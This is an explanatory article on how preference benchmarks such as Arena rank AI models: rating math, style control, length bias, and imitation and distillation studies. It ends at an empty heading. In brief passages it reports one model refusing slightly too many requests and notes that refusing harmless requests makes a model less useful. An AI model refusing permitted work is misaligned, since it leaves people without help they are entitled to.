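# Whether Preference Benchmarks Measure General Capability or Responsiveness and Style

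## How preference rankings work and what general capability means

A preference benchmark scores AI models by asking a judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The judge is usually a member of the public, sometimes another AI model, and there is no answer key. Most of the models tested are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best-known preference benchmark is Arena, a public website that launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer.

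Cheap models can do very well on preference leaderboards. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1,498 at a median cost of one cent per task, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model (one of the most capable available), scored 1,502 at 24 cents. The cheap model may be almost as capable, or voters may be responding to something else, such as how an answer looks or how readily the model gives it.

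Gemini 3.8 Flash is a fast variant, a smaller or cheaper member of a model family that the company sells for its speed and low price. OpenAI's mini models and Anthropic's Haiku models are also fast variants. Developers can improve a small model through distillation, which means training it to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. They can also improve the answers of a model of any size with extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, using more computation and time.

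### One battle

Suppose a visitor asks Arena for a three-day plan for Lisbon with a toddler. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each such comparison is called a battle, and a vote for A or B is called a decisive vote.

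Arena hides the models' names because people have favorites. According to its *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count toward the rankings. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the site's makers, also describes a keyword filter that removes conversations in which the name of a model or company appears. When drawing models, the site somewhat favors pairs of similar strength, because their order takes the most votes to establish.

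Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since March the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through the conversation, and that it has counted the resulting votes in its leaderboard since May 12. These battles have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding. Arena had to correct for two biases in the votes. Voters leaned toward the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

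### From votes to ratings

Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research group then running the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was moving to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. In chess, recent games should count more because players improve or decline. The group reasoned that the order of battles on Arena should not matter, because a fixed version of an AI model does not change and the site has the full record of battles.

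The Bradley–Terry model gives every contestant one number, its rating R, and ties ratings to votes by this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer then searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues use e instead of 10 in the formula and omit the 400, which changes only the units. On the 400-point scale, a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. Smaller leads work out as follows.

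| Lead in rating points | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 13 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The 13-point row comes from a real leaderboard. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that in early September 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the text board with 1,507 and Gemini 3.8 Flash was eighth with 1,494. Despite the seven-place gap, the formula gives the leader only about 52 of every 100 votes between the two.

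Ratings also let us compare models that have rarely been paired. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues analyzed, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its battles with an older GPT-4 (odds of about 2.1 to 1), which in turn won 80% of its battles with Mistral 7B, a small open model (4 to 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, these odds multiply, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mistral 7B at about 8.5 to 1, or 89% of the time. The actual figure was 90%. The same calculation is less accurate for Llama 2 13B, another small model. It gives 85%, while the actual figure was 79%, though from only 157 battles.

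Only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's rating doesn't change the formula's predictions, so each leaderboard has its own zero point. A rating of 1,100 on one leaderboard isn't comparable to 1,100 on another, even if both are on the same site.

LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which draws ratings together. If model A wins 50 battles, loses 20 and ties 30, its score is 65%, which gives it a lead of about 108 points. Without the ties, its score is 71% and its lead is about 159 points. Researchers who exclude ties will therefore find wider gaps than a leaderboard that counts them, even when the voters are the same.

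### Margins of error

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. LMArena's open-source leaderboard code calculates a 95% confidence interval for each one. If the voting were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rating. More votes make the interval narrower. In the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, IT之家 listed Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 ± 10, from 4,262 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520 ± 5, from 27,193 votes. Their intervals, 1,517 to 1,537 and 1,515 to 1,525, overlap, which is usually treated as a tie.

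Arena now prints two ranks for each model. The raw rank is the model's place in the list. The rank spread, as Arena defines it, runs from the best place the model could hold to the worst. The best place is one plus the number of models whose entire score interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound lies above the model's lower bound. On a board from mid-November, a Google model was ninth at 1,497 ± 4 with a spread of 4 to 20, so a headline calling it the ninth-best model would have overstated the result.

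A tie in this sense means that the votes are not enough to rank one model above the other, though the models may still differ. The overlap rule is also cautious. If two models are eight points apart and each has a margin of ± 5, their intervals overlap, but the margin on the difference is only about ± 7 if the errors are independent, so the higher-rated model is probably ahead. The intervals also account only for random variation in which votes were collected. If most voters prefer long answers, collecting ten times as many votes will make the rating more precise but will not remove that bias.

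### The arenas and the automated judges

Arena grew out of LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration among several universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. It is now a company that sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. By late November 2026, its text leaderboard was based on 9.2 million votes for 427 models.

Compar:IA is the French government's arena, which the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The prompts are 89% French, and many come from schools and universities. The site has its own Bradley–Terry leaderboard, whose positions its makers call indicative rather than definitive. Some of its pairings would not occur on Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026)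 finds that 8% of compar:IA's decisive votes come from a mode that deliberately pairs a large model with a small one, and 19% from pairs that users chose themselves.

Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users chat with a model of their choice, and during the conversation the platform occasionally invites them to compare its next reply with another model's, with the models' names hidden. They can decline, but only before seeing either answer. The voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid, but they get free use of expensive models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

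Human votes are slow to gather, so some benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that reads both answers and picks one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites scale and cost as the reasons. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to a fixed list of instructions with those of a reference model. Arena-Hard does much the same with difficult prompts taken from Arena's traffic. WildBench takes its tasks from real conversations with chatbots and gives the judge a checklist for each task. All of these benchmarks depend on the judge choosing as people would. In a test by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with Arena's voters on 76% of battles and with expert raters on 76% to 81%. The experts agreed with each other slightly more often, on 79% to 90%.

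### The case for asking users

When Chiang and colleagues made the case for Arena in 2024, most benchmarks were fixed lists of questions with known answers, such as multiple-choice exams. They had three complaints. The questions are closed, while people use chatbots for open-ended work. Because the list stays the same, its questions can leak into the text companies use to train new models, and a high score may then reflect memory. And many of the things people ask have no single correct answer to check against.

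A live site avoids each of these problems by letting visitors bring their own prompts. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. The researchers used software to group the prompts by topic and got 600 clusters, including poetry, medical questions and database queries. The largest held only 1% of the prompts. No fixed exam covers that many topics, and nobody can prepare by learning the questions in advance, since most future prompts haven't been written yet.

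On a slide for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". On this view, a model exists to be useful to its user, the user is the best judge of whether it was, and exam scores are at best a substitute. This is a serious argument, and it may be close to decisive for someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions. It is weaker when the user cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged other limits: their voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, chat prompts might not resemble professional use, and the votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

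### What a vote can reflect

General capability is the ability that shows up across many unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning and work, and that predicts results on new ones. A model that does well in law, algebra and software repair, for example, will probably do well in chemistry too. Researchers sometimes summarize general capability in a single number called a capability index. It might also predict a model's chat rating, but that rating can differ from the model's other results. In IT之家's tables for that November week, Claude Fable 5.2 was ten points behind Gemini 4 Neon on the text board, which is a tie given their margins of error. On Arena's separate board for agents, which scores models on longer tasks with tools, Fable led Neon by 27.4% to 18.3%.

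A visitor might ask for a script to clean up a spreadsheet and get two answers. The first is three bare lines that work. The second has headings, comments and a friendly explanation, but fails on blank cells. A visitor who runs both will vote for the first, and that vote is evidence about capability. One who only reads them may well prefer the second for its presentation, meaning its length, formatting and wording rather than its correctness or completeness. A visitor in a hurry might also prefer the second because the first model took half a minute or began by asking what the spreadsheet was for. That vote reflects responsiveness, which is how promptly and readily a model gives the user something that looks like what was asked for. Capability, presentation and responsiveness can all favor the same answer, since an able model often writes clearly and sees at once what the user wants. Whatever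 the reason for the vote, the site records only a choice of A or B.

A model's rating depends partly on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on movie recommendations. Under the rating formula, those win rates correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and about 23 points. Thirty prompts is a small sample, and a judge from GPT-4's own family may have been biased toward it, but neither problem could produce such a large difference between topics. An overall rating averages over all the prompts visitors submit, so if most of them are easy, a weaker model can tie with a much more capable one even when everyone votes carefully.

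Ratings also depend on how carefully people vote. The same researchers had graduate students re-judge 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not know which model was which, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of decent votes, which is reasonable, but both pairings were lopsided, and agreement is easier when one model is much stronger. The win rates are more informative. Against Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of battles according to the original voters, and 87% and 89% according to the two students. Those rates correspond to a rating lead of about 250 points from the voters and 330 to 370 from the students. The researchers attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters who made mistakes or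 missed factual errors. The voters ranked the two models correctly but made the weaker one look closer than it was.

A computer can at least measure an answer's length and formatting. Arena now includes both in the Bradley–Terry calculation to estimate ratings as if the two answers had the same length and formatting. This correction is called style control.

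## GPT-4o mini's high rank in 2024 and the correction for style

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a fast variant of its flagship model GPT-4o. It soon tied with GPT-4o for first place on Chatbot Arena, according to *GPT-4o mini rankings are collapsing* (Mengchen, 2024), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Many users doubted this ranking because the small model seemed worse than GPT-4o when they used it. Some concluded that Arena measured what people like but not what a model can do.

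LMSYS, which then ran the site, released 1,000 of GPT-4o mini's battles and an analysis of them. According to Mengchen, the analysis covered how often a model refused to answer, how long its answers were and how they were formatted, all of which could have affected the votes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted before the release that the company had optimized the model for human preferences.

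In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described checking this explanation against the battles, especially those with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model. He found that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. He wrote that people would expect GPT-4o mini to be nowhere near the top three on a test of peak ability. Lambert gave examples but no counts, and he already knew what LMSYS had concluded, so his reading is weak confirmation. It does show how a less capable model could win, since a visitor who gets a refusal from one model and an answer from the other will usually vote for the answer, even if the model that refused is more capable.

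LMSYS later built a correction that deals only with presentation, which includes length and formatting. It does not adjust for refusals, which are a matter of responsiveness.

### How style control works

The organizers introduced style control at the end of August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* The method uses four features of each answer. One is length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The other three are the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For every battle, a program compares the two answers on each feature:

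difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the answers' combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do answers of 40 and 20, but a reader would notice only the second difference. The formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second, and it gives 0.33 whenever one answer is twice as long as the other. The program then rescales the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary between battles.

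These four numbers go into the Bradley–Terry model as extra terms:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each β is a model's strength, each z is one of the rescaled differences, and each γ is the weight voters appear to give to the corresponding feature. Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary rating formula in different units. A computer fits the β and γ values simultaneously to the recorded votes. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone, as if every difference were zero.

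The calculation can separate strength from style because a model's answers vary in style. Suppose two models are compared on a thousand prompts, and each writes the longer answer about half the time. If each wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes that pattern to the weight for length. Any advantage that remains when the lengths match is attributed to the models' strengths. All models share the same four weights, so the method assumes that an extra list helps every model equally.

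LMSYS published the weights. To convert one into rating points, multiply by 400 / ln 10, or about 174.

| One standard deviation more of | Weight (γ) | Rating points | Win rate between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 51% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 51% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50% |

If two models are equally strong but one always writes answers that are one standard deviation longer in relative terms, that model will win 56% of their battles. The ordinary calculation gives it a 43-point lead, while the calculation with style control gives it none. A 43-point lead can make a difference of many places at the top of a leaderboard.

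Formatting looks unimportant in the table partly because heavily formatted answers tend to be long. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and the weights for headers and bold text also rose. Leaving formatting out raised the weight for length only from 0.249 to 0.267. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor.

The first version of style control has no term for refusals, though LMSYS mentioned words typical of refusals as a feature one could add. Since refusals are usually short, the length term probably absorbs some of their effect. The rest stays in the model's rating, so even a corrected rating partly measures willingness to answer. That may be fair, since a model that refuses harmless requests is less useful.

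### Which models moved

By late August GPT-4o mini had already fallen to a five-way tie for sixth on the uncorrected leaderboard, behind GPT-4o and four newer models. LMSYS published ranks before and after the correction for all prompts and for a "hard prompts" category.

| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
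| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August test version) | 6 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

After the correction, the five models that had tied for sixth separated largely by size. The three small, fast variants, from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, dropped to 9th, 11th and 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth, and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model, stayed sixth. Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger Anthropic model, gained six places. But the full-size Grok-2, also a large model, fell from second to fifth. ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI ran in its chatbot, was first in both categories with or without the correction, so good presentation did not account for its rank.

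GPT-4o mini ranked fourth on hard prompts before the correction for style, two places better than its overall rank, although one might expect difficult questions to expose a small model. Perhaps the prompts were not hard enough. The site uses software to sort prompts into categories, and Interconnects suspected that this category held prompts that look hard rather than ones that current models find hard. GPT-4o mini fell to 11th only after the correction. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept its fourth place on hard prompts, so the correction does not lower the rank of every small model.

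When LMSYS controlled for length alone, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eighth overall, and when it controlled for formatting alone, the model fell to 11th. This is consistent with Lambert's remark about the model's lists and line breaks. It does not prove that formatting mattered more than length, because the weights for lists and bold text in the formatting-only version also include some of the effect of length.

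### The earlier correction to AlpacaEval

LMSYS took the idea from work on AlpacaEval. A few months earlier, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily a model could raise its score by giving wordier answers. The benchmark has 805 fixed instructions, and for each one an AI judge based on GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's.

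The researchers had several models answer the instructions three times: normally, when asked to be as concise as possible, and when asked to "Answer with as much detail as possible." GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers score 50% because they are the reference. Its detailed answers scored 64.3% and its concise ones 22.9%. On Arena's scale, those rates correspond to about 100 points above the reference and 210 below it, although the model's knowledge was the same throughout. Claude 2.1 went from 9.2% when concise to 24.4% when detailed.

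Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length, and how difficult each instruction is for the reference model. They passed the length difference through a curve that flattens out, so that a thousand extra words count for little more than several hundred. To get the corrected score, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's scores then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Unlike Arena's later version, their regression estimates a separate length effect for each model.

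The correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. The biggest drops were among open models trained on human preferences, including a version of the small model Mistral that fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with developers of open models exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers, though they did not test that directly.

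Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena's ranking was not yet corrected for length, and Dubois and colleagues expected it to have its own biases. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the AI judge was more easily swayed by length than Arena's voters were, but it doesn't show that the corrected scores measure capability better.

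### Length as a sign of quality

Longer answers may win because people like length, or because they contain more of what the person asked for. LMSYS acknowledged that its data are observational. Nobody assigned answer lengths at random, so the regression can show only that longer answers tend to get more votes. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question where one model explains its steps. Explaining the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right. The regression attributes the whole advantage to length, so the correction also removes any advantage that came from being right.

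The terms for model strength solve part of this problem. If strong models write more than weak ones, the regression can attribute their wins to strength. But when a model's answer to a particular prompt is longer than usual, the regression cannot show whether the model padded it or knew more about the subject than its rival did.

Dubois and colleagues showed that a regression can badly confuse length with quality. They took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the reference answer and about as long. The truncated answers deserved to lose, and without any correction the full set scored 3.7%. A simple length correction raised the score to 25.9%. Since the bad answers were all short and the good ones were not, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. Adding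 a penalty that limits how much the regression attributes to length brought the score down to 12.2%. No company is likely to submit such answers, but a milder form of the same error could favor any model that writes briefly when it can't answer well.

LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which would test the effect of style more directly. Researchers could show people the same content at two lengths, or with and without headers, and count the votes. The AlpacaEval test with concise and detailed answers comes closer to this than Arena's regression does, because the researchers changed only the instruction. But a model asked for more detail adds information as well as words, and the judge in that test was an AI.

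### Later estimates from Arena's votes

The weight for length has barely changed since 2024. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* put it at 0.238, or 41 points per standard deviation, in a regression that also covered emoji and tone. An AI model classified each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones, but once the regression accounted for length, formatting and model strength, the weight for a very positive tone was only about an eighth of the weight for length. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell when the correction also included emoji and tone, and Claude 3.7 rose.

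That summer, LMArena released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 with *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which again found the style weights fairly stable over time. By August 2025 style control was the default for Arena's chat rankings. Arena noted that month that its new leaderboard for models with web search would default to rankings without style control, because style affected votes differently there. In 2026 Arena used the same method to correct for the two biases in its mid-conversation battles, adding a term for each to the regression.

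Liu (2026) used the 140,000-conversation release to test how well one could predict votes without knowing what the answers said. He measured 11 features, including word count, paragraph count and flattery, in about 98,000 battles. Given a random win and a random loss, his regression identified the win 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor, while flattery made no detectable difference.

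Stronger models may also write longer answers, so Liu looked separately at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. In those battles, the features predicted the winner only 58.5% of the time, and the weight for word count fell by 76%. Paragraphs and bullet points became relatively more important. Liu concluded that the top of the leaderboard had become "a beauty pageant". That conclusion is too strong, because the features predicted winners only somewhat better than chance. But his comparison may also understate the value of length. A model's win rate already includes whatever it gained from long answers, so if a wordy model and a terse one have the same win rate, the terse one is probably better in other ways, which will hide some of the advantage of length.

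Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) addressed quality more directly in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They combined the 2025 release with an earlier one of 100,000 conversations from June to August 2024 and kept about 128,000 battles in English. An AI model, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers could then examine how people vote when two answers have the same accuracy score, formatting and underlying model.

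For a voter with average tastes, an answer one standard deviation longer still won 60% of the time, equivalent to about 68 rating points. This isn't directly comparable with Arena's 43 points, because the researchers used a different scale for length and modeled ties and "both are bad" votes differently. Accuracy had the largest effect overall, but mainly when an answer was plainly poor. An answer scoring 7 beat one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, while a perfect answer beat one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. Near the top of the scale, voters therefore rewarded one standard deviation of extra length slightly more than an improvement from 7 to a perfect score.

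This is better evidence than the original regression that voters prefer length for its own sake, but it isn't conclusive. Many people would prefer the more complete of two equally accurate answers. The accuracy scores are also imprecise. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, the two judges put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band of low, middle or high. If longer answers are more accurate in ways the judge missed, some of the apparent preference for length is a preference for accuracy.

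Fradkin and colleagues also found large differences between people, which a single set of style weights cannot represent. They estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers and 46% dislike emoji. The average user slightly favors an answer with a table, but an estimated 42% prefer one without. About 16% of users appear to give no weight to accuracy as the judge scored it, though that share depends on the researchers' assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer.

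To measure how much these tastes matter, the researchers simulated a service that knows each user's preferences and picks the most suitable of ten models' answers. In predicted rather than real votes, its choices won 65% of the time against those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user in their sample. They won even though the models it picked averaged 63 on an index of capability benchmarks, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

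## Small models trained on a larger model's answers

GPT-4o mini is a closed model, so outsiders can only infer why voters liked it so much. Distillation experiments on open models are more informative because researchers choose what the small model learns from and can test it before and after training. In 2023, researchers found in one such experiment that small models could learn ChatGPT's writing style without acquiring its knowledge. Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the same basic method to make small models that beat much larger ones at mathematics.

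### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

By the spring of 2023, several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own imitation models.

The researchers began with three base models, which can continue a text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. These were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. They fine-tuned these models, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Their broad set had about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research collection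 and 10,000 exchanges from the chat service Discord. Their narrow set had about 6,000 short trivia questions with answers, which ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts about Wikipedia subjects.

The researchers then paid 71 crowd workers to compare the broadly trained imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The prompts included no programming, because crowd workers could not reliably check code. Three workers judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure counts ties in the imitation model's favor, so a model exactly as good as ChatGPT would also score above 50%. Even so, the result suggested that a model small enough to run on a single good computer was competitive with ChatGPT. Using GPT-4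 as the judge showed the same trends.

On tests with answer keys, the models trained on the broad set did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes did worse. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; and Natural Questions. More imitation data did not raise the scores, but a larger base model did.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
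|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 trivia questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on 6,000 well-chosen questions closed nearly two-thirds of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT, while training on a far bigger collection of general conversations widened it. The scoring may explain some of that widening, because answers on Natural Questions get credit only if they exactly match a short answer. The researchers suspected that conversational training conflicts with tests of this kind.

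Training changed the models' style much more than their knowledge. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also gave a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. GPT-4 rated 57% of the original LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, and 99% after training on only 20 million tokens. In one example, the researchers asked ChatGPT and an imitation model how one machine-learning algorithm improved on another. Both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct while the imitation model's was entirely wrong.

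Style is easier to copy than facts because nearly every ChatGPT answer in the training data sounds confident and organized, while a particular fact may appear only once. Gudibande and colleagues also pointed out that imitation data amounts to perhaps a thousandth of a base model's original training data. They believed that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it already has. If so, training on a stronger model's answers can do harm, because a student model that never learned the fact behind an answer may learn to produce something that only sounds like an answer.

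"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concludes that closing the capability gap between open and proprietary models would take either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or better base models, and it recommends working on the base models.

### Two forms of distillation

Anyone who imitates ChatGPT has only its text to work with. A developer who has the larger model itself, called the teacher, can give the smaller one, the student, more information. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the method of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match those probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

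D = Σ_v p_T(v) · log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. Developers often combine it with ordinary training on text, as in this formula from He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*:

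L = (1 − α) · (−log p_S(next token in the text)) + α · D

The setting α ranges from 0, where the student learns only from the text, to 1, where it learns only from the teacher. Developers can also flatten both distributions by raising a setting called the temperature, τ, so that the teacher's less likely choices count for more in training. They then multiply D by τ², because flattening would otherwise weaken the teacher's influence.

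The other form of distillation uses only the teacher's writing. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), which dealt with machine translation, the teacher translates the training sentences and the student trains on the results. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁ to y_N, the student minimizes

L = −Σ_n log p_S(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_{n−1})

This is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's text in place of human text.

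Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Under the first method, D is about 0.37, and training corrects all three probabilities at once. The second usually trains the student only on the word "Canberra", with a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the teacher completed the sentence thousands of times, the two methods would push the student toward the same probabilities, because the average of the second loss differs from D only by an amount that does not depend on the student. One sample carries much less information than the teacher's probabilities, but sampled text works without access to them, and even when the two models divide words into tokens differently.

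### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is trained to favor the ones that turn out right. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then collected 800,000 samples of R1's work and fine-tuned six open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama. Like the 2023 imitators, the six models learned only from sampled text, without reinforcement learning.

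The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, usually on a single attempt. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a collection of somewhat easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
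| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

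The 7B student solved six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. An earlier Qwen model of the same size, specialized in mathematics, solved 7.9%. AIME problems have definite answers, so good presentation cannot explain these gains. The gains were also uneven. The 1.5B student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but only half as many programming problems, and it scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

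DeepSeek also trained a Qwen 32B base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, well below the distilled model's 72.6%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared the 7B student with its base model over as many as 256 attempts per problem. The student could solve problems that the base model did not solve even with many attempts, so it had gained new methods from R1. Reinforcement learning alone mostly made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

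*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) proposes an explanation that divides a written solution into factual knowledge and reasoning behavior, which is the way the model breaks a problem into steps and organizes what it already knows. A wrong intermediate number usually spoils the final answer, but the solution may still be a good example of how to approach the problem. On this account, R1's text was better training data than ChatGPT's because it showed the work. An answer that gives only a conclusion doesn't show the student model how to reach it.

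In DeepSeek's tests of R1 and related models, a preference benchmark and a math test ranked two models in opposite orders. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained entirely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, solved 77.9% of AIME math problems but won only 24.7% of comparisons on the length-corrected AlpacaEval. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, solved 39.2% and won 70.0%. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the AI judge had good reason to mark them down.

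The last stage of R1's training included rewards from a model of human preferences. During that stage, R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8% and its MMLU score fell from 91.0% to 90.8%. But that stage also continued R1's training on reasoning, and R1's rating on the programming site Codeforces rose from 1,746 to 2,029, so the preference gain came with some gain in ability.

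### Stored facts

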